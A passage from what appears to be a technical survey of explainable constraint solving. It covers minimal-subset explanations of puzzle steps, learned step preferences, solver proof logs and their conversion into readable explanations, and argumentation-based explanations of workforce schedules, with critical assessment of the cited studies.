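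Most of the mismatches were in classic Sudoku. Demystify matched 20 of 29 basic and tough techniques and 12 of 29 "diabolical" ones, some of which involve MUSes of up to 56 constraints. It often found a different technique that players may consider easier, so some mismatches may be improvements. For the other puzzles, it matched 91 of 102. Espasa and colleagues write that it matched every step for Kakuro and Skyscrapers, but their results list 7 of 11 for one Kakuro guide and 12 of 14 for Skyscrapers.

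This is good evidence that a small MUS resembles a human explanation of a given deduction. It is weaker evidence about which deduction a person would make next, because the guides chose the deductions. Demystify often had a smaller MUS available elsewhere in the puzzle.

Espasa and colleagues studied the order of steps by comparing Demystify's complete solution of the "Miracle Sudoku" with a video of an expert solving it. This variant also forbids equal numbers a king's or knight's move apart and consecutive numbers in adjacent cells. Demystify's solution contained 49 steps that needed more than one constraint, each with three or four. Both the program and the expert found a trick specific to this variant: if one of two adjacent cells must be 4, neither can be 3 or 5. The program also extended the trick to three cells, which the expert never needed to do. On a second puzzle of the same type,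 the program had to choose among several MUSes of size five at four points, and its choices were harder to explain than the expert's, which showed that MUSes of equal size can differ in difficulty.

### Impossible problems and proofs of optimality

Step-wise explanations can also show why a problem has no solution, by making a contradiction the goal of the sequence. The same method explains why a solution is optimal, since requiring a better one also leads to a contradiction. Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences* that the greedy method produces too many steps for these purposes. It can derive many facts that play no part in the contradiction, whereas in a puzzle every step makes progress because every filled cell belongs to the solution.

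One of their examples has four variables, p, q, r and s, each between 0 and 3. The constraints are p + q ≤ 1, q + 2r ≤ 4, 3s + p + r ≤ 1, and that all four variables differ. A greedy program takes four steps:

1. From p + q ≤ 1, it derives that p and q are at most 1.
2. From q + 2r ≤ 4, it derives that r is at most 2.
3. From 3s + p + r ≤ 1, it derives that r is at most 1 and s is 0.
4. All four variables must now differ, but only the values 0 and 1 are available, which is a contradiction.

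The third and fourth constraints are enough by themselves. Since 3s + p + r ≤ 1, none of p, r and s can exceed 1, and three variables cannot all differ if they share only two possible values. The first two steps are unnecessary, but the program could not detect this when it made them, because each derived something new.

Bleukx and colleagues therefore simplify the sequence after building it. Working backwards from the contradiction, their program tries removing each step, recomputes what the later steps can derive, and leaves the step out if they still reach the contradiction. It then removes facts that the remaining steps don't need. They tested this on three sets of problems: Sudokus with a wrong number filled in, small factory schedules with deadlines too early to meet, and constraint models with deliberately inserted errors. The table gives the average number of steps.

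| Problems | Before simplification | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Sudokus with a wrong number | 79.6 | 26.3 |
| Factory schedules | 118.0 | 35.7 |
| Models with errors | 18.7 | 5.9 |

The remaining steps still use few constraints, between 1 and 1.2 on average. But they rely on more known facts than before, because each has to cover some of the reasoning in the deleted steps. A method that deleted fewer steps left simpler ones. Bleukx and colleagues did not ask users whether they preferred fewer steps or simpler ones, so it is unclear whether a 36-step explanation of a factory schedule is short enough for a planner to follow.

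Their experiments also show that reducing an impossible problem to a MUS, the minimal core of the previous two sections, can make it harder to explain. For the Sudokus, the explanation became slightly longer, with 27.9 steps instead of 26.3, and the hardest step in each sequence needed two constraints on average instead of one. The factory schedules showed the same pattern, but explanations for the models with errors became slightly shorter, with 5.5 steps instead of 5.9. A MUS can make the argument harder because it leaves out some constraints that would have simplified it. A row rule in Sudoku, for example, may follow from other rules and still be the quickest way to see why a number cannot go in a cell.

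### What counts as easy

All these programs assume that fewer constraints or a lower cost make a step easier to understand. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, give an example where size is misleading. In an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, the first cell of the bottom-right block must be a 6, and there are two ways to explain this:

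- The other eight cells of the block contain every number except 6. This uses eight facts and one constraint.
- The cell's row needs a 6. The two other blocks that the row crosses already have a 6 in another row, and the two remaining cells in the row contain 7 and 2. This uses four facts and three constraints.

The second explanation has seven parts and the first has nine, so a program that minimises the number of parts picks the second. Foschini and colleagues judge the first to be easier, and most people who have played Sudoku would probably agree. Giving each constraint a weight of 60 would make the program pick the first, but nobody knows in advance what weight each type of fact and constraint should have, or whether the weights should be the same for everyone.

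They therefore learn the weights from a user's choices. Each step is described by a list of *features*, such as the number of column rules it uses or the number of facts from the same block. Its cost is a weighted sum of these features. The program shows the user two explanations, and the user picks one or expresses no preference. After each choice, the program changes every weight w according to the rule

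w ← w + η × (feature value of the rejected step − feature value of the chosen step),

where η sets how strongly one answer counts. Suppose the only features are the numbers of facts and constraints, both weights start at 1, and η is 0.2. If the user prefers the explanation with eight facts and one constraint, the weight of a fact falls to 0.2 and that of a constraint rises to 1.4. The preferred explanation now costs 3 instead of 9, and the other costs 5 instead of 7.

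An existing method of this kind, the Choice Perceptron, often showed users pairs of explanations in which one was no better than the other on any feature, so the user's choice was obvious and the program learned little from it. Foschini and colleagues' method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one feature. It also favours comparisons on features that seem important to the user or that it has not yet explored much, and it rescales the features so that those with large values don't dominate learning.

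In the main test, thirty people each trained both methods on Sudoku steps, making up to 50 choices per method. They then went through a new Sudoku with a 56-step explanation made of the smallest possible steps. At each point, they compared the smallest step with one chosen using the learned weights. The table shows how often they preferred the learned step. The rest of the time, they preferred the smallest step or had no preference.

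| Choices used for training | MACHOP | Choice Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 16% |
| 30 | 71% | 45% |
| 50 | 73% | 39% |

After the methods had trained on only ten choices, participants preferred the smallest steps to those of either method, picking them in 52% of the comparisons with MACHOP and 63% of those with the Choice Perceptron. After 30 choices, participants clearly preferred MACHOP's steps to the smallest ones. More training did not help the Choice Perceptron, which had fallen slightly behind the smallest steps after 50 choices. Participants compared each method with the smallest steps, never the two methods with each other, so the 71% and 45% come from separate comparisons. Still, no participant picked the Choice Perceptron's steps more often than MACHOP's after 30 or 50 choices.

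Participants varied widely around these averages. After 30 choices, one preferred MACHOP's step only 30% of the time and another 91%. Either some people's idea of an easy step is harder to learn, or some people like the smallest steps. A single set of weights, such as 60 for a constraint and 1 for a fact, would suit some readers better than others.

Foschini and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred, not which they understood. They did not test whether participants could spot a faulty step, or solve a similar position on their own after reading a good explanation. People may also prefer an explanation because it looks familiar, and Sudoku players have had a lot of practice completing blocks.

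Foschini and colleagues hope to apply the method to industrial problems. In their nurse rostering example, a step could explain a nurse's night shift by the other nurses' requests for earlier shifts and the minimum number of staff needed at night. The program would have to learn its weights from someone's choices, and the planner who makes the roster is most likely to have time for 30 comparisons. But the nurse who gets the night shift may find a different explanation easier to follow.

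## Turning a solver's proof into a step-wise explanation

Step-wise explanations are slow to compute because the program runs new searches for every step. But a solver that reports "no solution" has already made a long series of deductions, and a *certifying* solver records them. Bleukx and colleagues build step-wise explanations from this record, which avoids most of the searching. The record needs a lot of rewriting first, because its format is meant for programs that check the solver's work.

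### Why solvers write proofs

Anyone can check a solution by testing it against each constraint, but a report that no solution exists gives them nothing to test, and such reports are sometimes wrong. Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Stage Proof Logging Framework to Certify the Correctness of CP Solvers*, cite tests with automatically generated inputs that exposed bugs in nearly all the solvers in a 2022 competition. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports four solvers, including the widely used z3, that declared satisfiable problems unsatisfiable. Such errors are dangerous when an engineer uses a solver to look for faults in a chip design, because the engineer would take "unsatisfiable" to mean that the design has no fault.

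A proof log lets a separate program, the checker, test every deduction. The checker doesn't need information about how the solver found the proof, and a faulty solver can still produce a correct proof. Checkers are much simpler than solvers, so there is less room for bugs, but Philipp also found errors in three checkers. Some researchers therefore write *formally verified* checkers, which come with a computer-checked proof that they accept only correct logs.

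### What a SAT proof contains

The yearly SAT competition requires solvers to produce proofs. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines a common format for them. Each line of a DRAT log adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. The proof is complete when it adds the *empty clause*, which has no members and so can never be true.

Take these four clauses, which together rule out every combination of values for x and y:

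1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A log for this formula needs only two lines, "x" and the empty clause. To test the first line, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2, so x must be true and the checker adds it to the formula. To test the second line, the checker starts from x being true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 4. Each test is quick because the checker only follows forced values. Most of the clauses that a solver learns from its dead ends pass this test, so the solver can produce much of the log by copying them out as it runs.

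DRAT also allows lines that do not follow from the formula. For example, if x never appears negated, a log may add the clause "x". The new line rules out any solution in which x is false, but changing x to true in such a solution cannot violate a clause, so the line cannot remove every solution.

Under the general rule, the log may add a clause C that contains a variable or negated variable l if C passes a check against every clause D that contains the opposite of l. The checker removes that opposite from D and joins the rest to C with "or", and the result must pass the forced-value test. Deletions need no test, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. They mainly reduce the checker's work.

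A DRAT log does not record which clauses each line depends on, so the checker has to find them. A related format, LRAT, lists them in the order the checker needs them. In the example, the list for the first line is 1, 2. If the new clause "x" is number 5, the list for the second line is 5, 3, 4. These lists resemble the justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system, but they refer to clauses, not to anything a user wrote.

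### A proof of 200 terabytes

In 2016, a SAT solver settled whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Since 3² + 4² = 5², for example, 4 must be red if 3 and 5 are blue. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer more than two decades earlier. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

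Their formula has one variable for the colour of each number. Each triple produces two clauses, one to prevent three reds and the other to prevent three blues. A computer can check a colouring up to 7,824 in a second. To show that no valid colouring exists up to 7,825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and then check it in another 16,000.

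*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an even more thorough check, in which a formally verified checker went through a regenerated proof of all million cases. The proof filled 389 terabytes in a more detailed format. Checking it took 2,608 days of processor time but at most 67 megabytes of memory. The result still depends on the formula representing the problem correctly, but Heule and colleagues generated the formula with a program of only 19 lines.

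The proof is therefore about as certain as a proof can be, and no one can read it. Heule and colleagues themselves call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did find a partial reason for the failure at 7,825. They first fixed the colour of 2,520 as red, which loses nothing because swapping the two colours turns any valid colouring into another. With that choice made, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 625 and 7,800 are always blue. Then:

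- 7,825 cannot be red, because 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²;
- 7,825 cannot be blue, because 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

Anyone with a calculator can follow this argument. But a reader will then want to know why those four numbers must have those colours, and the only known answer is another large computation.

Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether an enormous list of cases is the best anyone can do. Others doubted that the result was mathematics at all. A *Nature* headline read "but is it really maths?" (reproduced in Norman's 2016 article for the University of Texas, *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof*). In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) replied to such scepticism by welcoming proofs "beyond human understanding" and arguing that the methods have meaning because they are useful in safety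 and verification. Heule still defends this position and thinks that most mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025).

A certificate seems to be enough for an engineer who needs to know whether a chip can fail, because it makes the solver's "no" reliable. But a planner whose schedule is impossible probably believes the solver already and wants to know what to change, and a certificate doesn't help with that.

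### Proof logs for constraint solvers

Constraint solvers were slower to adopt proof logs because they combine many kinds of constraints, each with its own propagation methods. Flippo and colleagues report that none of the leading solvers entered in two 2023 competitions could write a proof. Earlier experimental systems made solving at least three times slower, and some produced files larger than a hundred gigabytes even for small problems.

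Flippo and colleagues reduced the overhead of logging by having the solver record only the clauses it learns. After the solver finishes, another program removes the clauses that the proof doesn't need and fills in the missing propagation steps. In their tests, it removed between 20% and 90% of the clauses, and logging often added less than 10% to the solving time. Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues later added a formally verified checker for these logs (*Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*, 2026). Users have to trust only the checker's definition of what the constraints mean, which is about 200 lines long.

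These logs use a format called DRCP. Each line consists of one or more statements joined by "or", each about one variable, such as b ≥ 3. A line follows either from a single solver-level constraint or from earlier lines, and the log lists which.

### One definition for proofs and explanations

Bleukx and colleagues describe both logs and explanations as *abstract proofs*. An abstract proof is a sequence of pairs (R₁, C₁), (R₂, C₂), ..., (Rₙ, Cₙ), where Cᵢ is the set of constraints derived in step i and Rᵢ is the set of reasons for them. It is valid if every step meets two conditions:

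- every assignment that satisfies all the reasons in Rᵢ also satisfies Cᵢ;
- each reason is a constraint of the problem or the conclusion of an earlier step.

If the last step derives a contradiction, the problem has no solution. The first condition excludes DRAT lines that remove solutions, such as the choice of red for 2,520. DRCP logs contain no such lines.

A DRCP log and a step-wise explanation both fit this definition, but their steps differ. A step in a log cites solver-level constraints or earlier lines, and it may conclude an "or" statement about several variables, including auxiliary ones. A step in an explanation cites user-level constraints and known facts, and it may conclude only facts about single variables from the user's problem. For example, both can contain "Task A starts by hour 3", but only a log can contain "Task A starts by hour 3, or task B starts at hour 7 or later".

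To convert a proof log, the program removes the steps that aren't allowed in an explanation. If a later step cites the conclusion of a removed step, the program makes it cite the reasons for that conclusion instead. The proof stays valid because those reasons imply the conclusion, but the later step now involves more reasoning.

### Converting the proof for a small schedule

Bleukx and colleagues illustrate the conversion with four tasks, each of which must start at a whole hour from 0 to 6. Machine 1 runs task A, which takes three hours, and task C, which takes four. Machine 2 runs task B, which takes four hours, and task D, which takes five. Each machine can run only one task at a time, A must end before B starts, and C must end before D starts. No schedule meets all these conditions.

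In the log below, a, b, c and d are the starting hours. The translation adds an auxiliary variable for the order on each machine, where p means that A runs before C and q means that B runs before D.

| Line | Reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ends before B starts | a ≤ 3 or b ≥ 7 |
| 2 | line 1 | a ≤ 3 |
| 3 | A ends before B starts | a ≤ −1 or b ≥ 3 |
| 4 | line 3 | b ≥ 3 |
| 5 | if not p, C ends before A starts | p or a ≥ 4 or c ≤ −1 |
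| 6 | lines 2 and 5 | p |
| 7 | if q, B ends before D starts | not q or b ≤ 2 or d ≥ 7 |
| 8 | lines 4 and 7 | not q |
| 9 | if p, A ends before C starts | not p or a ≤ −1 or c ≥ 3 |
| 10 | lines 6 and 9 | c ≥ 3 |
| 11 | if not q, D ends before B starts | q or b ≥ 7 or d ≤ 1 |
| 12 | lines 8 and 11 | d ≤ 1 |
| 13 | C ends before D starts | c ≤ 2 or d ≥ 2 |
| 14 | lines 10, 12 and 13 | contradiction |

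No task can start before hour 0 or after hour 6, so the solver gets from line 1 to line 2 by dropping alternatives such as b ≥ 7.

The conversion first removes every line whose conclusion mentions p or q (lines 5 to 9 and 11). Line 10, which derives c ≥ 3, cited two of the removed lines and now cites a ≤ 3 and the two solver-level constraints about the order of A and C instead. Line 12 changes in the same way.

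Next, the program replaces each solver-level constraint with the user-level constraint it came from. The two constraints about A and C become "machine 1 runs one task at a time". The program must remove the auxiliary variables before this step, because no user-level constraint can imply a statement about p.

The program then trims the proof by deleting any step that no later step uses, though this log has none. Finally, it removes lines 1, 3 and 13, whose conclusions involve two variables each. Five steps remain:

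1. A must end before B starts, so a ≤ 3.
2. For the same reason, b ≥ 3.
3. Machine 1 runs one task at a time and a ≤ 3, so c ≥ 3.
4. Machine 2 runs one task at a time and b ≥ 3, so d ≤ 1.
5. C must end before D starts, which is impossible if c ≥ 3 and d ≤ 1.

This is already a step-wise explanation, but the program can make it smaller by *minimising* the reasons. It works backwards from the contradiction. For each step that it still needs, it treats the denial of the conclusion as a hard constraint and extracts a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) of the possible reasons. The last step turns out not to need d ≤ 1. If C starts at hour 3 or later, it ends at hour 7 or later, and D has to start by hour 6. Steps 2 and 4 then serve no purpose, which leaves three steps:

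1. B starts by hour 6 at the latest and A must end first, so A starts by hour 3.
2. C cannot finish before A starts, so it must run after A on machine 1 and starts at hour 3 or later.
3. C then ends at hour 7 or later, which is too late for D.

The program could also have kept d ≤ 1 and dropped c ≥ 3, since C cannot end before hour 4. The explanation would then have been about machine 2, again in three steps with one constraint each. As with the car order, the reader may see either of two correct reasons.

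*Local* minimisation chooses only among the reasons that a step already cites. *Global* minimisation can use any user-level constraint and any earlier conclusion in the proof, so it may find a simpler reason that the solver did not use, but it takes longer.

Even global minimisation avoids much of the work in the earlier methods. When a problem has no solution, any true statement about any variable could be the next step, so those methods have to compare many candidates. Here the log determines which facts to explain and in what order, and the program only has to find good reasons for them.

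### Speed and quality

Bleukx and colleagues compared their conversion with the 2023 method from the previous section, which builds a sequence greedily and then simplifies it. They used the same three kinds of unsolvable problem: 100 Sudokus, 100 job-shop problems (factory schedules with five jobs of five tasks each), and 102 faulty constraint models.

The plain version, which trims the proof without minimising it, was about 100 times faster than the earlier method on the Sudokus and job-shop problems. On the faulty models, the earlier method ran out of memory or exceeded the one-hour limit in 29 of the 102 cases. Even the slowest version of the conversion was at least ten times faster than the earlier method on all three sets.

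The table shows the average number of steps in an explanation, followed by the average number of user-level constraints in its hardest step. For the faulty models, the averages cover only the 73 that every method finished.

| Method | Sudokus | Job-shop problems | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conversion | 85.9 / 7.5 | 24.3 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 3.5 |
| With local minimisation | 82.0 / 4.2 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.1 |
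| With global minimisation | 62.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.0 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 7.3 / 1.4 |

On the job-shop problems, the minimised explanations were almost as short as the earlier method's, and their steps were just as small. But these problems were easy to explain. At least half had a one-step explanation, in which a single constraint was impossible to meet by the deadline. The solver's proofs for the same set contained 148 learned clauses on average, so much of a solver's work can be irrelevant to why a problem has no solution.

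On the Sudokus, explanations built from the log are more than 50% longer than those of the earlier method, even with global minimisation, and the hardest step needs nearly three times as many constraints. Much of the difference in constraints comes from a few very hard steps, since in more than half the Sudokus no step needed more than one constraint. Bleukx and colleagues conclude that some facts are easier to explain than those in the log. The conversion can find better reasons for the facts in the log, but it cannot add easier facts to it.

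They call the globally minimised explanations similar in quality to those of the earlier method. That is fair for the job-shop problems and most of the faulty models, but it overstates their quality for the Sudokus. They measured quality only by counting steps and constraints, and did not test the explanations on readers.

The conversion is meant for problems too large for earlier methods to explain, but most of the evidence comes from small ones. Bleukx and colleagues chose problems near the limit of what an earlier method could handle so that they could compare it with the conversion. Solvers routinely handle much larger problems, whose proofs may be much harder to shorten.

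### What disappears with the auxiliary variables

In the small schedule, p had a clear meaning. Line 6 of the log established that A runs before C, which a person explaining the failure would probably have said. The conversion removed this line because p was not part of the user's problem. A reader of the finished explanation must work out again that there are two orders to consider on machine 1 and that one of them is impossible. This is easy with two tasks, but a step that combines a dozen such choices could be very hard to follow.

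Keeping the auxiliary variables would not always help, because many would mean nothing to users. Bleukx and colleagues acknowledge that extra variables could make a proof shorter, but they leave open how to present them to users, since modelling systems introduce them in many different ways. If every step before the contradiction concerned an auxiliary variable, the conversion would remove all those steps and leave a single one listing a set of conflicting constraints, which is an unsatisfiable core.

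The experiments give only limited evidence of how much this matters. The solver, Pumpkin, could handle the Sudoku and job-shop constraints directly, so those proofs contained no auxiliary variables. In the faulty models, removing auxiliary variables cut the average proof from 230 learned clauses to 78. That eliminated two thirds of the solver's intermediate conclusions before trimming began, and nobody has checked how many of them a reader would have found useful.

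The conversion also removes conclusions about several user variables, such as "either A starts by hour 3 or B starts at hour 7 or later". Scheduling proofs consist largely of such statements, because a solver that searches keeps learning which combinations of choices fail. Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026), in *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, address problems that need a lot of search. They also start from proof logs, but break complex steps into nested explanations, ideally with one user-level constraint per step. They report that concise explanations are often possible even when the solver needed a large search. Some explanations, however, are deeply nested, so the reader has to track several assumptions at once.

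## Argumentation as an explanation of work schedules

Most of the explanations so far show why a problem has no solution. When a roster is valid, a nurse with a long shift usually wants to know instead why a colleague couldn't take one of the jobs. In *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling*, Čyras and colleagues treat each possible assignment as an argument. A roster is then a set of arguments that must be defensible against the alternatives.

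### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a theory of which arguments a person can accept together. It uses only the conflicts between arguments, not their content. An *argumentation framework* is a directed graph (Args, ⇝), where Args is the set of arguments and a ⇝ b means that a attacks b.

Suppose some friends are planning a picnic, and three arguments come up:

- a: "Let's eat in the park."
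- b: "We can't, because rain is forecast."
- c: "That forecast was for yesterday."

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that meets two conditions:

- the set is *conflict-free*, meaning that no member attacks another member or itself;
- the set attacks every argument outside it.

The only stable extension in this example is {a, c}. Nothing attacks c, so the set has to include it. That rules out b, the only attacker of a, so the set has to include a as well.

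Other frameworks have several stable extensions or none. If two arguments attack each other, each of them alone is a stable extension. An argument that attacks itself cannot belong to a stable extension, so if nothing else attacks it, the framework has none.

### A schedule as a set of arguments

Čyras and colleagues study a simple scheduling problem. Several nurses divide jobs of known length among themselves. Any nurse can do any job, and each job needs exactly one nurse. The aim is for the last nurse to finish as early as possible.

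For every nurse and every job, the framework contains the argument "this nurse does this job". Two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different nurses. A schedule corresponds to the set of arguments for its assignments, and it is *feasible* if it gives every job exactly one nurse. Čyras and colleagues prove that a schedule is feasible exactly when its set of arguments is a stable extension.

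For the first half of the proof, suppose the set is stable. If two nurses had the same job, their arguments would attack each other and the set would not be conflict-free. If no nurse had a certain job, the set would contain no argument about that job. Only arguments about the same job attack each other, so nothing in the set would attack the excluded argument "nurse 1 does this job". Both cases contradict stability, so every job has exactly one nurse.

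For the second half, suppose every job has exactly one nurse. The set then contains one argument per job. Arguments about different jobs do not attack each other, so the set is conflict-free. Any argument outside the set assigns a job to a nurse who does not have it, so the set's argument about that job attacks the outside argument. The set is therefore stable.

With two nurses and three jobs, for example, the framework has six arguments and eight stable extensions, one for each way of assigning the jobs.

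### Two tests on the busiest nurse

A feasible schedule can still be bad, for example if it gives every job to the same nurse. Čyras and colleagues therefore test whether a small change would help the busiest nurse. Suppose this nurse works C hours in total, including a job of length p, and a colleague works D hours.

- *Move:* giving the job to the colleague helps if D + p < C.
- *Swap:* exchanging the job for a shorter one of the colleague's, of length q, helps if D + p − q < C.

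If no move or swap helps, they call the schedule *efficient*. To include these tests in the framework, they adapt its attacks to the schedule. If a move would help, they remove the attack by "the busiest nurse does this job" on "the colleague does this job", because the busiest nurse should not be competing for it. If a swap would help, they add an attack by the colleague's current assignment on the busiest nurse's.

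Take three jobs of 4, 3 and 2 hours. Nurse 1 has the first two and nurse 2 has the third, so the last nurse finishes after 7 hours. Four changes would improve this schedule:

| Change | Nurse 1's hours | Nurse 2's hours | Finishing time | Effect on the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the 3-hour job | 4 | 5 | 5 | removes an attack |
| Move the 4-hour job | 3 | 6 | 6 | removes an attack |
| Swap the 4-hour and 2-hour jobs | 5 | 4 | 5 | adds an attack |
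| Swap the 3-hour and 2-hour jobs | 6 | 3 | 6 | adds an attack |

In the first row, "nurse 1 does the 3-hour job" originally attacked "nurse 2 does the 3-hour job", and the program removes that attack. Nothing else in the schedule's set attacks the nurse 2 assignment, so the set is no longer a stable extension. The missing attack is the explanation, and a template turns it into a sentence from which the user learns that moving the 3-hour job to nurse 2 would improve the schedule.

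If the user makes the move, the program builds a framework for the new schedule. Nurse 2 is now the busiest, with 5 hours, and no further move or swap helps. The set is stable, and 5 hours is the best possible time because two nurses cannot divide 9 hours of whole jobs more evenly.

### Absent nurses and other fixed decisions

A ward manager may also require or forbid certain assignments. If a nurse must not do a job, the program makes the argument for that assignment attack itself, so no stable extension can contain it. If a nurse is absent, the program does this for every job. If a nurse must do a job, perhaps because they volunteered, the program removes every attack on the argument for that assignment, so every stable extension must contain it.

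All the explanations have one of two forms. Either one argument in the schedule's set attacks another (or itself), or the set fails to attack an alternative:

| What the program checks | Attack within the set | Missing attack on an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | two nurses have the same job | nobody has the job |
| Efficiency | a swap would help | a move would help |
| Fixed decisions | a nurse has a forbidden job | a nurse lacks a required job |

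Čyras and colleagues suggest representing a cancelled job by forbidding every nurse to do it. But their definitions require a feasible schedule to assign every job, so no schedule would be feasible. Deleting the job avoids the problem. If the fixed decisions really do leave a job that nobody may do, every schedule also fails, and an unsatisfiable core would be a better way to show which decisions conflict.

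### Passing the tests without being the best

Suppose nurse 1 has jobs of 7, 3 and 3 hours (13 in total), and nurse 2 has jobs of 5, 3 and 3 hours (11 in total). Moving a 3-hour job from nurse 1 to nurse 2 would leave nurse 2 with 14 hours, and moving the 7-hour job would leave nurse 2 with 18. Swapping the 7-hour job for the 5-hour one would reverse the totals, and swapping it for a 3-hour job would leave nurse 2 with 15. The schedule therefore passes both tests.

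But if one nurse takes the 7-hour and 5-hour jobs and the other takes the four 3-hour jobs, both finish after 12 hours. To reach this schedule from the original one, nurse 1 has to exchange two jobs for one, which neither test considers. A user who is told that the original schedule is efficient could easily conclude that no better one exists.

Čyras and colleagues accept incomplete tests in return for speed. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no program can explain in *polynomial time* (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) why an arbitrary schedule is optimal. Their tests take time at most roughly proportional to n²m² for n jobs and m nurses. Finding a stable extension can also be hard, but the tests only check whether a given set is one, which is quick.

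Individual schedules can nevertheless have simple proofs of optimality. The jobs in the last example add up to 24 hours, so two nurses cannot finish in under 12. This explanation is shorter than a list of failed moves and swaps, and it proves the schedule optimal, but the framework does not support explanations based on such bounds, which Čyras and colleagues leave to future work.

The move test does at least rule out very bad schedules. If the busiest nurse works C hours and has a job of length p, every colleague must work at least C − p hours, or moving the job would help. The average workload is then also at least C − p. No schedule can take less time than the average workload or the longest job, so the best finishing time is at least C − p and at least p. These two bounds add up to C, so a schedule that passes the test takes at most twice as long as the best one.

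Ties cause an error in the other direction. Čyras and colleagues claim that every optimal schedule passes both tests, but their proof overlooks that two nurses can be equally busy. Suppose one nurse has a 6-hour job, a second has two 3-hour jobs and a third has nothing. This schedule is optimal, because one job alone takes 6 hours. But it fails the move test, because the second nurse could give a job to the third. That would be fairer, but contrary to the explanation, the last nurse would not finish any earlier. The claim is correct when there are only two nurses.

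### Travel, skills and instruments

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025), Leigh, Letsios and colleagues extend the method to workers who travel between sites. They developed the extension with Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. A worker's cost is now half the working time plus half the distance travelled. For example, a worker who travels 5 units to a job, works for 3 units of time and travels back has a cost of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5.

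The move and swap tests now compare these costs, and two more tests check whether each worker visits their sites in a sensible order. If a worker lacks a skill that a job requires, the argument for that assignment attacks itself. Each instrument, such as a van or a toolkit, must also have exactly one worker, and a job must go to the worker who holds its instruments.

The order of visits is difficult to represent because the arguments record who does a job but not when. A self-attack shows that a job is in the wrong place on a worker's route but not where it should go, so the program has to try all the positions again before it can suggest one. In *Explainable Optimal Scheduling for Workforce Management using Argumentation*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the work, Leigh (2023) concedes that argumentation may not be the most suitable method for finding the best schedule or for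 computing results efficiently.

The extension also allows workers to take different times over the same job, which removes the guarantee that a passing schedule takes at most twice as long as the best one. In one of Leigh's examples, three workers share three jobs. Each worker could do one of the jobs in an hour, another in two hours and the third in four. Each has their two-hour job. Rotating the jobs among them would give everyone their one-hour job, but any swap between two workers leaves one of them with a four-hour job, so the schedule passes. If the times were 1, 10 and 100 hours, a passing schedule could take ten times as long as the best one.

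Leigh's tool suggests a change only if it lowers the highest cost among all the workers. This avoids pointless moves like the one in the 6-hour example, but if two workers tie for the highest cost, helping only one of them does not lower it, so the tool suggests nothing. For this reason, it approved a real Terranova schedule with 30 workers and 132 jobs in which the busiest workers had 19,200 minutes of work. Leigh then broke the tie by adding travel distance to the cost, and the tool's suggestions reduced the highest workload to 12,000 minutes. Terranova's schedule may still have been good, because the tool ignored when jobs had to take place.

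### The Terranova study

Leigh and colleagues tested their tool on 28 Terranova employees. Each participant answered two sets of seven questions, one by hand and the other with the tool. Two of the four groups finished the first set by hand before they saw the tool, while the other two alternated between the methods. The set answered by hand also varied between participants, so a difference in difficulty between the sets should not have favoured either method.

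In most questions, participants saw a schedule that was invalid or could be improved, and had to give a better one and its highest cost. Some questions involved only time or distance, and others added skills or instruments. In one question in each set, participants had to pick the best of three schedules. The whole study took nearly two and a half hours on average.

| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
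| Correct answers | 54% | 74% |
| Median time per question | 368 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Mean time per question | 527.5 seconds | 135.8 seconds |

Both differences are statistically significant: χ²(1, N = 608) = 24.95, p < 0.0001 for accuracy, and t(354) = 9.04, p < 10⁻¹⁷ for time. The tests treat the answers as independent, but 608 of them came from only 28 people, so the exact p-values are unreliable. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in median time.

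The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Leigh and colleagues counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. Anyone who followed the suggestions until none were left was therefore correct by definition. They were stricter about costs and accepted only the lowest value found. On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best, and the participants' finishing times were all optimal by the tool's standards. The participants seem to have taken a lack of further suggestions as proof that they had finished.

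Participants did better by hand than with the tool on two questions. One was a choice between three schedules, which they could answer by looking at the routes. The other involved a job that needed two instruments, which two different workers held. The tool's suggestions to move the job formed a loop, because whichever worker got the job lacked one of the instruments. The solution was to move an instrument first. Only 29% of all answers to this question were correct. Like the car buyer who sees one conflict at a time, participants using the tool saw accurate explanations, but none showed the whole problem.

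### How much of the improvement is due to argumentation

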